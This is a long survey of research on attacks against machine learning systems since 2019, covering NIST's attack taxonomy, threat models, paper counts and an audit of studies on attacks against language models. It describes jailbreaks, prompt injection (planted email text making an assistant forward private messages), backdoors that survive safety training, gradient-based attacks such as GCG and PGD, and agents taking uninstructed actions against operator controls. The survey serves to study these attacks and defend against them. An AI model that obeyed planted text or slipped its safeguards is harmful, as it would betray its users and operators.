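# The growth of research on vulnerabilities in machine learning systems since 2019, and what it has found

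## Machine learning systems, their attackers and the kinds of weakness

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects many spam and ordinary emails and runs a training algorithm, which adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until its answers fit the examples. A model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "spam" or "stop sign", is called a classifier. A language model produces text. Both kinds can fail in ways that their makers never saw in testing, and some people have reasons to cause those failures.

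A vulnerability in a machine learning system is a weakness that lets someone violate one of its security properties: correct behaviour, confidentiality (outsiders do not learn what ought to stay secret) or availability (the system works when its users need it). Researchers call the study of these weaknesses adversarial machine learning. The field started with spam filters in the early 2000s and grew much larger after 2013, when two groups found a general method for fooling neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. It has since spread to language models and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter.

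### Where an attacker can get in

In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts training data or training updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers of large models commonly scrape their data from public websites that they do not control. A published dataset may contain only labels and web addresses, so each user has to download the contents afresh. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. Malware detectors are similarly exposed because they learn from files that anyone can submit to virus-sharing services.

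Training itself is harder for attackers to reach, unless the developer lets others take part. A company that outsources training to a cloud service has to trust that service with the whole process. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them into one model, and a hijacked device can send a bad update. Attackers can also target the code, because training programs rely on third-party libraries, and tampering with even a basic component such as the random number generator can damage the result. Language models go through several rounds of training. The first uses a vast amount of scraped text. Later rounds, which are partly meant to curb harmful output, use smaller sets of human-written answers and human judgements. Developers may gather these from large numbers of people, any of whom could be hostile.

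At release, some developers publish the model's parameters, which lets anyone inspect the whole model and modify it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. Attackers can publish models too. Companies often build products on models that somebody else trained, so an attacker can offer one with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have made backdoors that survive both further training by the customer and additional safety training.

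Other developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it through an interface. An attacker can then only send inputs and read outputs, but can still fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries using recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Repeated queries can also reveal training data or allow the attacker to copy the model. The attacker's success depends heavily on what the interface returns, since a confidence score with each answer gives more information than a label alone.

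Finally, a developer may put the model inside a larger product, such as an email client or a search assistant that reads documents before it answers. An attacker can then leave text in a web page or an email for the model to read, without contacting the model directly. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. If the model is an agent, the planted text can affect its actions as well as its written output.

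The platform around the model also has ordinary software flaws. The NIST taxonomy excludes these as a matter for traditional cybersecurity and covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

A claim that an attack works, or that a defence holds, means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) writes the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. A grey-box attacker might know X and f but have to collect substitute data, train a stand-in model on it, and hope that an attack on the stand-in also works on the real target. A black-box attacker has only estimates of all four.

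Biggio and Roli add that even this last attacker always knows something about the system. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. Attackers need some knowledge of this kind, because adding code that never runs, for example, won't help a malware author evade a detector that only watches what programs do when they run.

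Few real attackers have white-box access. Researchers assume it anyway because it gives a worst case, and a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less. For the same reason, they want defences tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes three attacker goals: breaking down availability, violating integrity (making the model misbehave to the attacker's advantage) and compromising privacy. Privacy here includes the secrecy of the model's parameters, which most security engineers would call confidentiality. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The types of access it lists are control over training data, labels, source code, the model, its inputs or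 outside resources that the model will read, and the ability to send queries.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. Any wrong answer that lets the stream through will do. The pirate may know almost nothing about the detector but has complete control of the video, as long as the audience can still follow the fight. The changes don't need to be subtle, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen.

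NIST first proposed a common vocabulary in a draft, NIST (2019), which a new series replaced in 2023. The latest edition the agency lists is from March 2025. The table below mostly follows that edition, but uses confidentiality in place of privacy.

| Class of attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example (evasion) | Use | Control of the input; sight of the parameters helps, but queries can suffice | Correct behaviour | Stickers on a road sign make a classifier misread it |
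| Energy-latency attack | Use through an interface | Queries | Availability | Chosen inputs make each answer slow and costly |
| Poisoning | Data collection or training | Some of the training examples, sometimes their labels | Correct behaviour or availability | Fake spam full of everyday words teaches a filter to block ordinary mail |
| Poisoned training update | Training | One or more devices in federated learning | Correct behaviour or availability | A hijacked phone sends updates that spoil the shared model |
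| Backdoor | Data collection, training or release, then use | Training data, code or parameters, and later the input | Correct behaviour | A small patch on any image produces the label that the attacker chose |
| Membership inference | Use through an interface | Queries | Confidentiality | An outsider learns that a patient took part in a study of a rare disease |
| Training-data extraction | Use through an interface | Queries | Confidentiality | Given the start of a document, a model completes it with a real phone number |
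| Model extraction | Use through an interface | Queries, or signals from the hardware | Confidentiality | A rival rebuilds a paid model from its answers |
| Jailbreak | Use through an interface | Queries | Correct behaviour (the developer's restrictions) | A user sets up a role-play in which the model drops its refusals |
| Direct prompt injection | Use through an interface | Queries | Correct behaviour or confidentiality | A user gets a chatbot to recite its operator's hidden instructions |
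| Indirect prompt injection | Use inside a larger system | Control of a web page, email or file | Any of the three | Text in an email makes an assistant forward private messages |

### Vulnerability, error and misuse

Many failures are not vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause trouble without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Misuse of a working model is a separate problem. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite letter to a bank, and gets one, may have attacked the bank but has not compromised the chatbot's security.

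If someone puts stickers on a stop sign to make a car misread it, and the car does, this is a vulnerability, and the property it breaks is correct behaviour. If the same stickers had been put up with no thought of cars, the classifier would receive the same pixels and give the same wrong answer, but this would be called an error. The distinction follows from the definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever its other properties.

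If a self-driving car misreads a sign in fog, that is an ordinary error, because nobody made the fog. But attackers can also exploit errors they did not cause. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong. Similarly, a saboteur who knows that the car misreads signs in fog, and waits for a foggy morning, turns that error into a vulnerability. An engineer could not tell an error from a vulnerability by looking only at the model, because the difference is whether someone can use the weakness for a purpose. This is why a threat model has to come first.

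A jailbreak, in which a user talks a chatbot out of a refusal, is harder to classify. The chatbot's instructions may be accurate, but the user has deliberately bypassed a restriction that the developer trained into it. If correct behaviour includes refusing, the jailbreak exploits a vulnerability, and whatever the user then does with the answer is misuse. A user who gets the same text from a model without restrictions has not bypassed anything. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy renamed its "Abuse" class "Misuse" and put jailbreaks under it. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev explained the change as a way to handle a wider range of exploits.

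Damage done by agents is harder to classify, because it can be neither intended by an attacker nor a wrong answer. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions against their operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat whatever an agent does because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, so those actions still count as attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a similar division in NIST's plans for its general guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

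### The dispute over small perturbations

Much of the research on altered inputs before 2019 followed one set of rules. The attacker receives a random input, such as a photograph of a cat, and may change it only within a small numerical limit, often too small for a person to notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences and asked who would attack a real system that way.

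Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what the altered input has to preserve. Someone pirating a boxing match must keep the content recognisable. Someone on a face-recognition blacklist who wants to get past cameras and guards can wear any disguise that does not arouse suspicion. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the email from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. These attackers are real, or at least believable. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a compelling example of an attacker who needs a change that nobody can distinguish from the original, but found none.

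They strongly criticised the literature's favourite example, the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They made a similar case against the "adversarial" licence plate. It would only guarantee that a human reviews the photograph, and drivers can already buy clear sprays that are supposed to overexpose the plate.

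They also objected that many of the defences increased the error rate on unaltered inputs, which helps an attacker who simply tries inputs until one works. To show how narrow the protection could be, they tested the best defence of the time for recognising handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks limited to small changes. When they altered the background of each image but left the digit legible, the defence failed completely. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to produce an error.

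The usual reply is that such inputs expose failures worth knowing about, whether or not anyone would use them in an attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, made a version of this argument in it under his own name. He wrote that work on small changes is useful basic research when it sheds light on how deep networks function, and that it may later bear on security. He also disagreed with his colleagues about which errors count, arguing that for security, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them between models. A simple method of altering images may produce only a tiny share of all possible inputs and still defeat most undefended models.

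Goodfellow's point about predictability is a good reason to study small changes, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a defence against them makes a product safer. He and two colleagues had set up the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems, and by 2018 the best solutions apparently did not. Later evidence from real attacks also favours the critics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

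### The field at the end of 2018

Biggio and Roli argue that attacks on machine learning began with simpler systems than neural networks, contrary to common belief. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted evidence, such as particular words) and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures. The spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the puzzles that websites use to keep spam programs out. Researchers also attacked training data, poisoning that of a system that generates signatures for computer worms in 2006 and that of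 a spam filter in 2008.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues introduced a new method of attack. They used a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input, to compute an alteration that would fool it. Szegedy and colleagues did this to deep networks for image recognition, with changes that people could not see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review.

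Work on other weaknesses of machine learning models was just starting. In 2017 Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, the first backdoor of this kind. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier gave the chosen label to any image with the patch. Shokri and colleagues applied membership inference, which Homer and colleagues had introduced for genetic data, to machine learning. They trained many imitation models to learn how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and other records. Tramèr and colleagues copied models from several online prediction services by sending them queries.

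Altered inputs had by far the most developed literature. Carlini (2018), a reading list for newcomers to the topic, has separate branches for transfer between models, detection, attacks in the physical world and formal verification. Gilmer and colleagues noted that, by July 2018, three papers by Carlini and Wagner, one of them with Athalye, had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

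## How many papers there are, and what the counts measure

Researchers now post more papers on adversarial examples and related attacks to arXiv in a month than Biggio and Roli counted in the two years to late 2017. Nobody has counted every paper on vulnerabilities in machine learning, partly because those who count them disagree about what the field includes. Some count only papers on altered inputs, while others count all work on AI safety. Their totals range from a few hundred papers a year at leading AI conferences to about 33,000 articles over six years.

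### Carlini's list and its successor

The longest-running count comes from a public list of papers on adversarial examples that Nicholas Carlini kept as a by-product of his reading. In November 2019 he described the list as unfiltered and put it at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a research group in Tokyo announced a continuation. The list grew by about 12,700 papers in just under six years, an average of roughly 180 a month.

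The continuation by Waseda University lists 2,806 papers submitted to arXiv between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about 244 a month. That monthly count is a third higher than the earlier average. Some increase is likely, since a six-year average includes the slower early years, but the Waseda group also selects papers differently, which could account for some of the difference.

The group trained a linear classifier on Carlini's entries. It scores each paper from 0% to 100% based on how often each word appears, with extra weight for words that are rare in other papers. The list shows every paper that scores at least 40%. On papers held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.998, which means it scores a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list above a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

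That is a very good result for ranking papers, but it doesn't guarantee a good count. Most papers on arXiv have nothing to do with adversarial examples, so even a small error rate can let in many of them. Suppose that 10,000 papers arrive in a month, that 200 of them belong on the list, and that the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It would add 98 papers that don't belong and inflate the count by almost half. (These numbers are invented, to show the size of the effect.)

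The count also depends heavily on the 40% threshold. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, about 130 scored 60% or more, and only about 40 scored 90% or more. Raising the threshold to 60% would therefore cut the month's count by roughly two-fifths. If the scores can be read as probabilities, Carlini would more likely than not have left out a paper that scores 45%.

Judging by their titles, some of the August entries look like mistakes. A paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection scored 73%, and one on recognising machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil scored 71%. Both are about using machine learning as a detector. Many other entries cover backdoors, poisoned documents, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are attacks on machine learning but not adversarial examples in the usual sense. These tend to score lower. Around ten of the 25 papers that scored between 60% and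 69% deal with attacks on language models, compared with around five of the 40 highest-scoring papers. A stricter threshold would therefore change what the field appears to be about, as well as how large it appears.

The classifier could also miss new kinds of attack that researchers describe in new words, because it learned its vocabulary from papers that appeared before September 2025. This problem will grow with time. The figure of 244 a month is best understood as the number of recent papers whose wording resembles that of the papers on Carlini's list.

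The same group keeps a second list, on the security of AI in physical systems, which goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by target: self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and other embodied AI. The main list also includes work on robots, with at least five August papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements.

### Counts by country and company

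The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning and breaks them down by the authors' countries and employers. Its growth figures compare 2019 with 2024.

| Country | Growth | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 395% | 3,848 | 11.7 | 12% |
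| Singapore | 119% | 641 | 44.9 | 2% |
| China | 105% | 8,984 | 25.9 | 27% |
| Australia | 89% | 1,013 | 39.8 | 3% |
| South Korea | 64% | 930 | 25.5 | 3% |
| Canada | 42% | 867 | 26.7 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 1,405 | 35.0 | 4% |
| Japan | 12% | 710 | 20.7 | 2% |
| United States | −9% | 6,064 | 43.3 | 18% |
| Germany | −13% | 905 | 30.6 | 3% |

Dividing China's 8,984 articles by its 27% share gives a total of about 33,300 articles. The same calculation gives about 33,700 from the American figures and 32,100 from the Indian figures. These estimates are approximate because ETO rounds the shares to whole percentages, but a total between about 32,800 and 33,500 would fit all three. Adding up the countries' counts would count some articles more than once, since an article with Chinese and American authors is included in both countries' counts.

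India's annual output of articles rose almost fivefold and China's doubled, while the United States and Germany published less in 2024 than in 2019. American articles received an average of 43 citations each and Indian articles 12. This comparison puts fast-growing countries at a disadvantage, because more of their articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. ETO also has a separate table of much more heavily cited articles. The shares in that table imply a total of about 3,300 articles, so it probably covers the most-cited tenth. China has 32% of these, the United States 26% and India 5%.

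ETO's estimate of 33,000 articles in six years is more than twice the number on Carlini's list, which had fewer than 14,000 entries after a longer period. ETO's count covers more than arXiv and a wider topic than adversarial examples, but the word "adversarial" could also have inflated it. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. There is no attacker, and most papers on these networks have nothing to do with security, but any count that relied heavily on the word would include them.

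ETO's country and company tables do not separate papers on generative adversarial networks from papers on attacks. Nvidia's citation average suggests that the data may include some of the former. Nvidia has only 32 articles in the data, but they average 239 citations each, more than twice the average of any other company in the top ten, and its researchers are better known for building generative adversarial networks than for work on attacks. This is weak evidence, since one or two famous papers of any kind could produce the same average. If the count includes many papers on these networks, it would distort the field's growth as well as its size, because image researchers largely moved to other methods in the early 2020s. That shift could account for part of the American decline.

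Companies contribute little of the published work, and the top ten together account for at most about 2.5% of it. Microsoft leads with 140 articles, followed by Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125 and IBM with 120. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone has 545. Nine of the ten most productive organizations are in China, and the tenth is in Singapore. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* warns that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep research to themselves for security or competitive reasons, or publish it on their own websites, which ETO's database does not cover. These omissions probably matter even more for language models, since their developers often release security findings in their own reports.

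### Growth compared with all AI research

A field can grow quickly just because the research around it is growing. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts roughly 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The average increase was about 9% a year, though the last year's was only 6.3%. At the average rate, AI research as a whole would have grown by about half between 2019 and 2024. By this measure, Chinese and Indian work on adversarial machine learning outpaced AI research generally, while American work fell well behind.

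ETO's total comes to about 5,500 articles a year, or between 2% and 3% of AI publishing. That share is approximate because the two organizations use different databases and definitions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on medical uses of AI at roughly 10% of all English-language AI research.

Conference papers allow a fairer test, because the venues stay the same from year to year. Stanford HAI searches the papers accepted at six AI conferences for keywords related to responsible AI. Four (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) cover AI in general, and two smaller ones (AIES and FAccT) specialise in ethics and fairness. "Security and safety" is one of four topics within responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has the figures up to 2024, and the 2026 edition adds another year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

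| Year | Security and safety papers | All responsible AI papers | Security and safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 162 | 329 | 49% |
| 2020 | 168 | 489 | 34% |
| 2021 | 215 | 644 | 33% |
| 2022 | 285 | 696 | 41% |
| 2023 | 276 | 992 | 28% |
| 2024 | 521 | 1,278 | 41% |
| 2025 | 641 | 1,521 | 42% |

The number of security and safety papers roughly quadrupled in six years. Most of the increase came in 2024, when the number almost doubled, and growth then slowed to 23% in 2025. But Stanford HAI also found that responsible AI papers made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share it describes as flat since 2019. Security and safety did not become a larger part of responsible AI either, so their share of all papers at these conferences has probably not risen much, if at all. Their number grew because the conferences now accept far more papers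 overall.

The underlying numbers are less steady than "flat" suggests, however. From 2023 to 2024, the share of responsible AI papers fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. At AAAI it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Swings of this size make it hard to detect a modest trend in either direction.

Security and safety is the largest topic in responsible AI and added the most papers. The 2026 report also calls it the fastest-growing, but it started with more papers, and the other topics all grew faster in proportion. Between 2019 and 2025, papers on fairness and bias went from 57 to 462, those on privacy and data governance from 39 to 248, and those on transparency and explainability from 89 to 405. Even in the latest year, privacy grew by 33%, compared with 23% for security and safety.

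This series is an imperfect count of vulnerability research because it includes AI safety work that involves no attacker and leaves out the security conferences, where many of the attacks in this field first appeared. The 2025 edition notes that its privacy figures are probably too low because some of that work goes to venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The series would also change if researchers moved papers between AI and security conferences, even if the amount of research stayed the same.

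The national figures show how unstable such counts can be. For 2024, the first edition lists 669 responsible AI papers from the United States and 268 from China, but the second edition lists 788 and 322. For 2025, the second edition lists 812 from China and 394 from the United States, exactly half the 788 it lists for 2024. Chinese output has certainly grown, but a reversal this large in one year may partly reflect a change in how the report assigns papers to countries.

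### An audit of 932 papers on attacks against language models

None of these series shows what the newer papers are about. The largest attempt to find out, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), covers 932 arXiv papers on attacks against language models, dating from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. They took the papers from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models.

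Iyer and colleagues gave the text of each paper to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told it to extract every specific attack that the paper described or cited, but to ignore general categories, defences and anything that happens during training, such as poisoning. This produced 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers, and the other 69 papers had none. They then merged different names for the same attack, partly with handwritten rules, and arrived at 2,521 distinct attacks. Gemini also sorted about 95% of these into 507 types.

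The figure of 2,521 is somewhat too high. It includes 161 entries that the authors discarded on manual review because they were not attacks or fell outside the subject. The classification's 507 types also include 106 that no paper in the collection mentions, which the authors added from their own reasoning about threats.

| Class | Distinct attacks | Papers | Mentions | Share of mentions that papers present as new |
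|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 1,350 | 712 | 2,869 | 21.9% |
| Prompt injection | 267 | 192 | 472 | 31.4% |
| Service disruption | 103 | 49 | 134 | 34.3% |
| Information disclosure | 84 | 55 | 101 | 39.6% |
| Manipulating how the model generates text | 62 | 44 | 82 | 41.5% |
| Methods for finding attacks | 492 | 606 | 2,465 | 11.0% |

Jailbreaks are by far the most common category, appearing in 712 of the papers. Service disruption, which covers attempts to make a model slow, expensive or useless, appears in 49. Unlike the other rows, the last row covers methods of searching for attacks, and most of these methods produce jailbreaks. Prompt injection here means only indirect prompt injection. Attacks that extract training data or copy a model fall under information disclosure, which makes up a tiny part of this collection but has a substantial older literature outside it.

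The number of papers containing attacks rose from 3 in the first half of 2023 to 42 in the second, then to 74 and 120 in the two halves of 2024. There were about 183 in each half of 2025 and 259 in the first half of 2026. The last figure is incomplete because Iyer and colleagues accessed the database in April. The counts also depend on how much effort Promptfoo put into collecting papers, and the company has published no rules for what it includes. Iyer and colleagues estimate that research on language-model security already includes more than 10,000 papers, so their collection would be less than a tenth of it.

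To test how representative the database was, they compared it with the references in an independent survey of attacks on agents. The survey cited 26 attack papers that fitted the database's stated subject, but the database included only 8 of them. They say their classification still covers all the techniques in the missing 18 papers, because other papers cite them. That is reassuring about the range of techniques, but the proportions in the table will still be wrong if the database misses two-thirds of the papers on one topic and far fewer on another.

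#### The decline in the share of safety bypass

Iyer and colleagues also sorted attacks by what the attacker gains. They call an attack a "safety bypass" if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and "system hijacking" if it succeeds only when the model takes an action, such as sending a file or running a program. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, safety bypass fell from 92% to 74% of distinct attacks, and system hijacking rose from 5% to 16%.

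The proportions changed, but the number of attacks rose in all four target categories, including safety bypass. The starting point is weak, since only 42 papers date from the second half of 2023. Still, the direction is believable because agents became much more common over these years, and an attacker can only hijack a system that can act. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini assigned the same attack target in 94.5% of 200 cases, so the trend probably doesn't depend on which model did the sorting.

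#### Twenty-nine names for one attack

The most-mentioned attack in the collection is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that searches for a string of text that makes a language model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259 papers.

Counting attacks by name therefore counts some of them many times. The classification also has the opposite problem, because 60 of its types each contain ten or more different techniques, and one type, for altered images, contains 126. The number of attacks depends on how different two of them must be to count separately, and the counts in this one paper range from 401 types to 2,521 distinct attacks.

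#### How much of it is new

Of 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) were new. The authors report that 18.4% of mentions were of new attacks, and take this to mean that about a fifth of newly reported attacks add something to the classification. The percentage does not support that reading, because mentions include every time a paper cites an old attack for comparison. A famous method such as GCG adds hundreds of mentions to the total, while a new attack can count as new only in the paper that introduces it.

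Neither percentage measures originality very well. Gemini marked an attack as new when a paper presented it as its own contribution, so the percentages mostly reflect researchers' own claims. The authors corrected 33 false claims, many of which they found because two papers claimed the same attack. If a researcher reinvented an obscure method and no other paper in the collection mentioned the original, the reinvention would still count as new.

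The share of mentions that were new fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later, then rose to 20.4% by 2026. Iyer and colleagues describe this as stabilising at around 18% and suggest that the field is maturing. They also report that a reviewer checked 13 papers by hand and found that Gemini had extracted 76 of 85 attacks, and that all nine it missed were little known. If Gemini misses obscure attacks more often than well-known ones, it may also undercount new ones.

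#### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing attacks or defences. To see which attacks the main benchmarks cover, Iyer and colleagues drew up a grid of 24 combinations, pairing each of four targets (safety bypass, system hijacking, theft of information and service disruption) with each of six techniques. They defined each technique by the defence it gets past. For example, obfuscation disguises a request to get it past an input filter, and persuasion works against the model's training to refuse.

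They then read the documentation of three benchmarks and placed each one on the grid themselves. HarmBench, which tests 18 ways of getting harmful text out of a model, covers four combinations, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test whether planted text can hijack an agent or steal information through it, both cover the same other two. Together, the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 combinations (25%), or four if partial coverage is excluded. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, covered no additional combinations.

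No benchmark covers service disruption or techniques that manipulate a model's internal workings as it runs, though published attacks in both areas have been effective. One attack made models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning while still giving correct answers, which would run up a large bill without any visible sign of trouble. Another cut a service's capacity to 1% of normal with five requests a minute. A benchmark would have to measure cost and delay, as well as whether the output is harmful, to detect either attack.

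The 25% figure treats all 24 combinations as equally important. If each is weighted by the number of attack types in it, the same benchmarks cover about 80%. Iyer and colleagues reject this weighting because they think it rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers already study. That objection is fair, but it doesn't justify equal weights. Five of the 24 combinations contain no attack types, and Iyer and colleagues say two of those would require an attacker to beat two separate defences at once. A benchmark designer could reasonably leave those for later.

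The grid has a more serious inconsistency. One of the five empty combinations, where the authors found no attack types in the literature, is stealing information through planted text. Yet they list both InjecAgent and AgentDojo as testing this combination, and InjecAgent includes a dedicated set of data-stealing cases. Such attacks clearly exist, so the model or the classification must have put them elsewhere. The authors also claim that the three benchmarks don't overlap, but this is true only between HarmBench and the other two.

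Their checks suggest that such errors are common for single combinations but rarer for broad categories. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 classifications correct, but only 73% of the 15 that concerned information disclosure. When Claude repeated the sorting, it chose the same combination as Gemini in 80.5% of cases. The exact coverage percentage is therefore not very reliable, but the gap in service disruption does not depend on it, because the authors found that gap by reading what each benchmark measures.

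A security vendor also has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests miss important threats. Iyer and colleagues released their data, classification and code, so researchers without that interest can redo the analysis or add newer benchmarks to the grid.

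## 2019 to 2021: altered inputs that fool classifiers, and defences that failed

Before language models became the main target, research on altered inputs mostly dealt with image classifiers. Its record is fairly easy to check, because attackers and defenders agreed on a numerical statement of the problem. The attacker takes an image x with the correct label y and looks for a small change δ (delta) that makes the classifier's answer as wrong as possible:

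maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and L is its loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The budget ε (epsilon) limits the size of the change δ. If f mislabels the changed input x + δ, that input is an adversarial example in the narrow sense that Gilmer and colleagues criticised.

Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. Image files usually store each colour of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice, lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit allows a few large changes or many small ones.

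### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear classifier has this weakness if its input contains enough numbers. Suppose such a classifier separates cats from dogs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colours per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that one photograph of a cat scores +0.6.

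The attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight by 8/255, or about 0.031, and raises each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the total by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 move it in the same direction, for a combined 0.96. The score falls to −0.36, and the output changes to "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.02, which is why a classifier can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

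In general the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers the input contains. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, an attacker can move the total further in a larger image, provided the weights don't shrink as the image grows.

### Finding the change

A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient shows which way to push each pixel from where the image currently stands. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

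δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a maximum change of a quarter of the brightness range. One network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

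One big step is crude, since the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many small steps instead:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y)))

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and changes each pixel by a small amount α. If a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection step Proj brings it back to the limit. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Carlini and Wagner's attacks instead search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

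Both methods need the model's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient, for instance by submitting slightly different copies of an image and seeing how the confidence scores change. If the interface returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. Such attacks are slow, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they can match gradient attacks if run for long enough.

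A transfer attack is developed on a stand-in model and then tried on the real target, so the search needs no queries to the target. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, images made to fool one network caused a 19.6% error rate on a second that had been trained on attacked images, and the error rate in the other direction was 40.9%. Tramèr and colleagues consider transfer attacks weak evidence about whether a defence works. Two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if their training started from different random parameters, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

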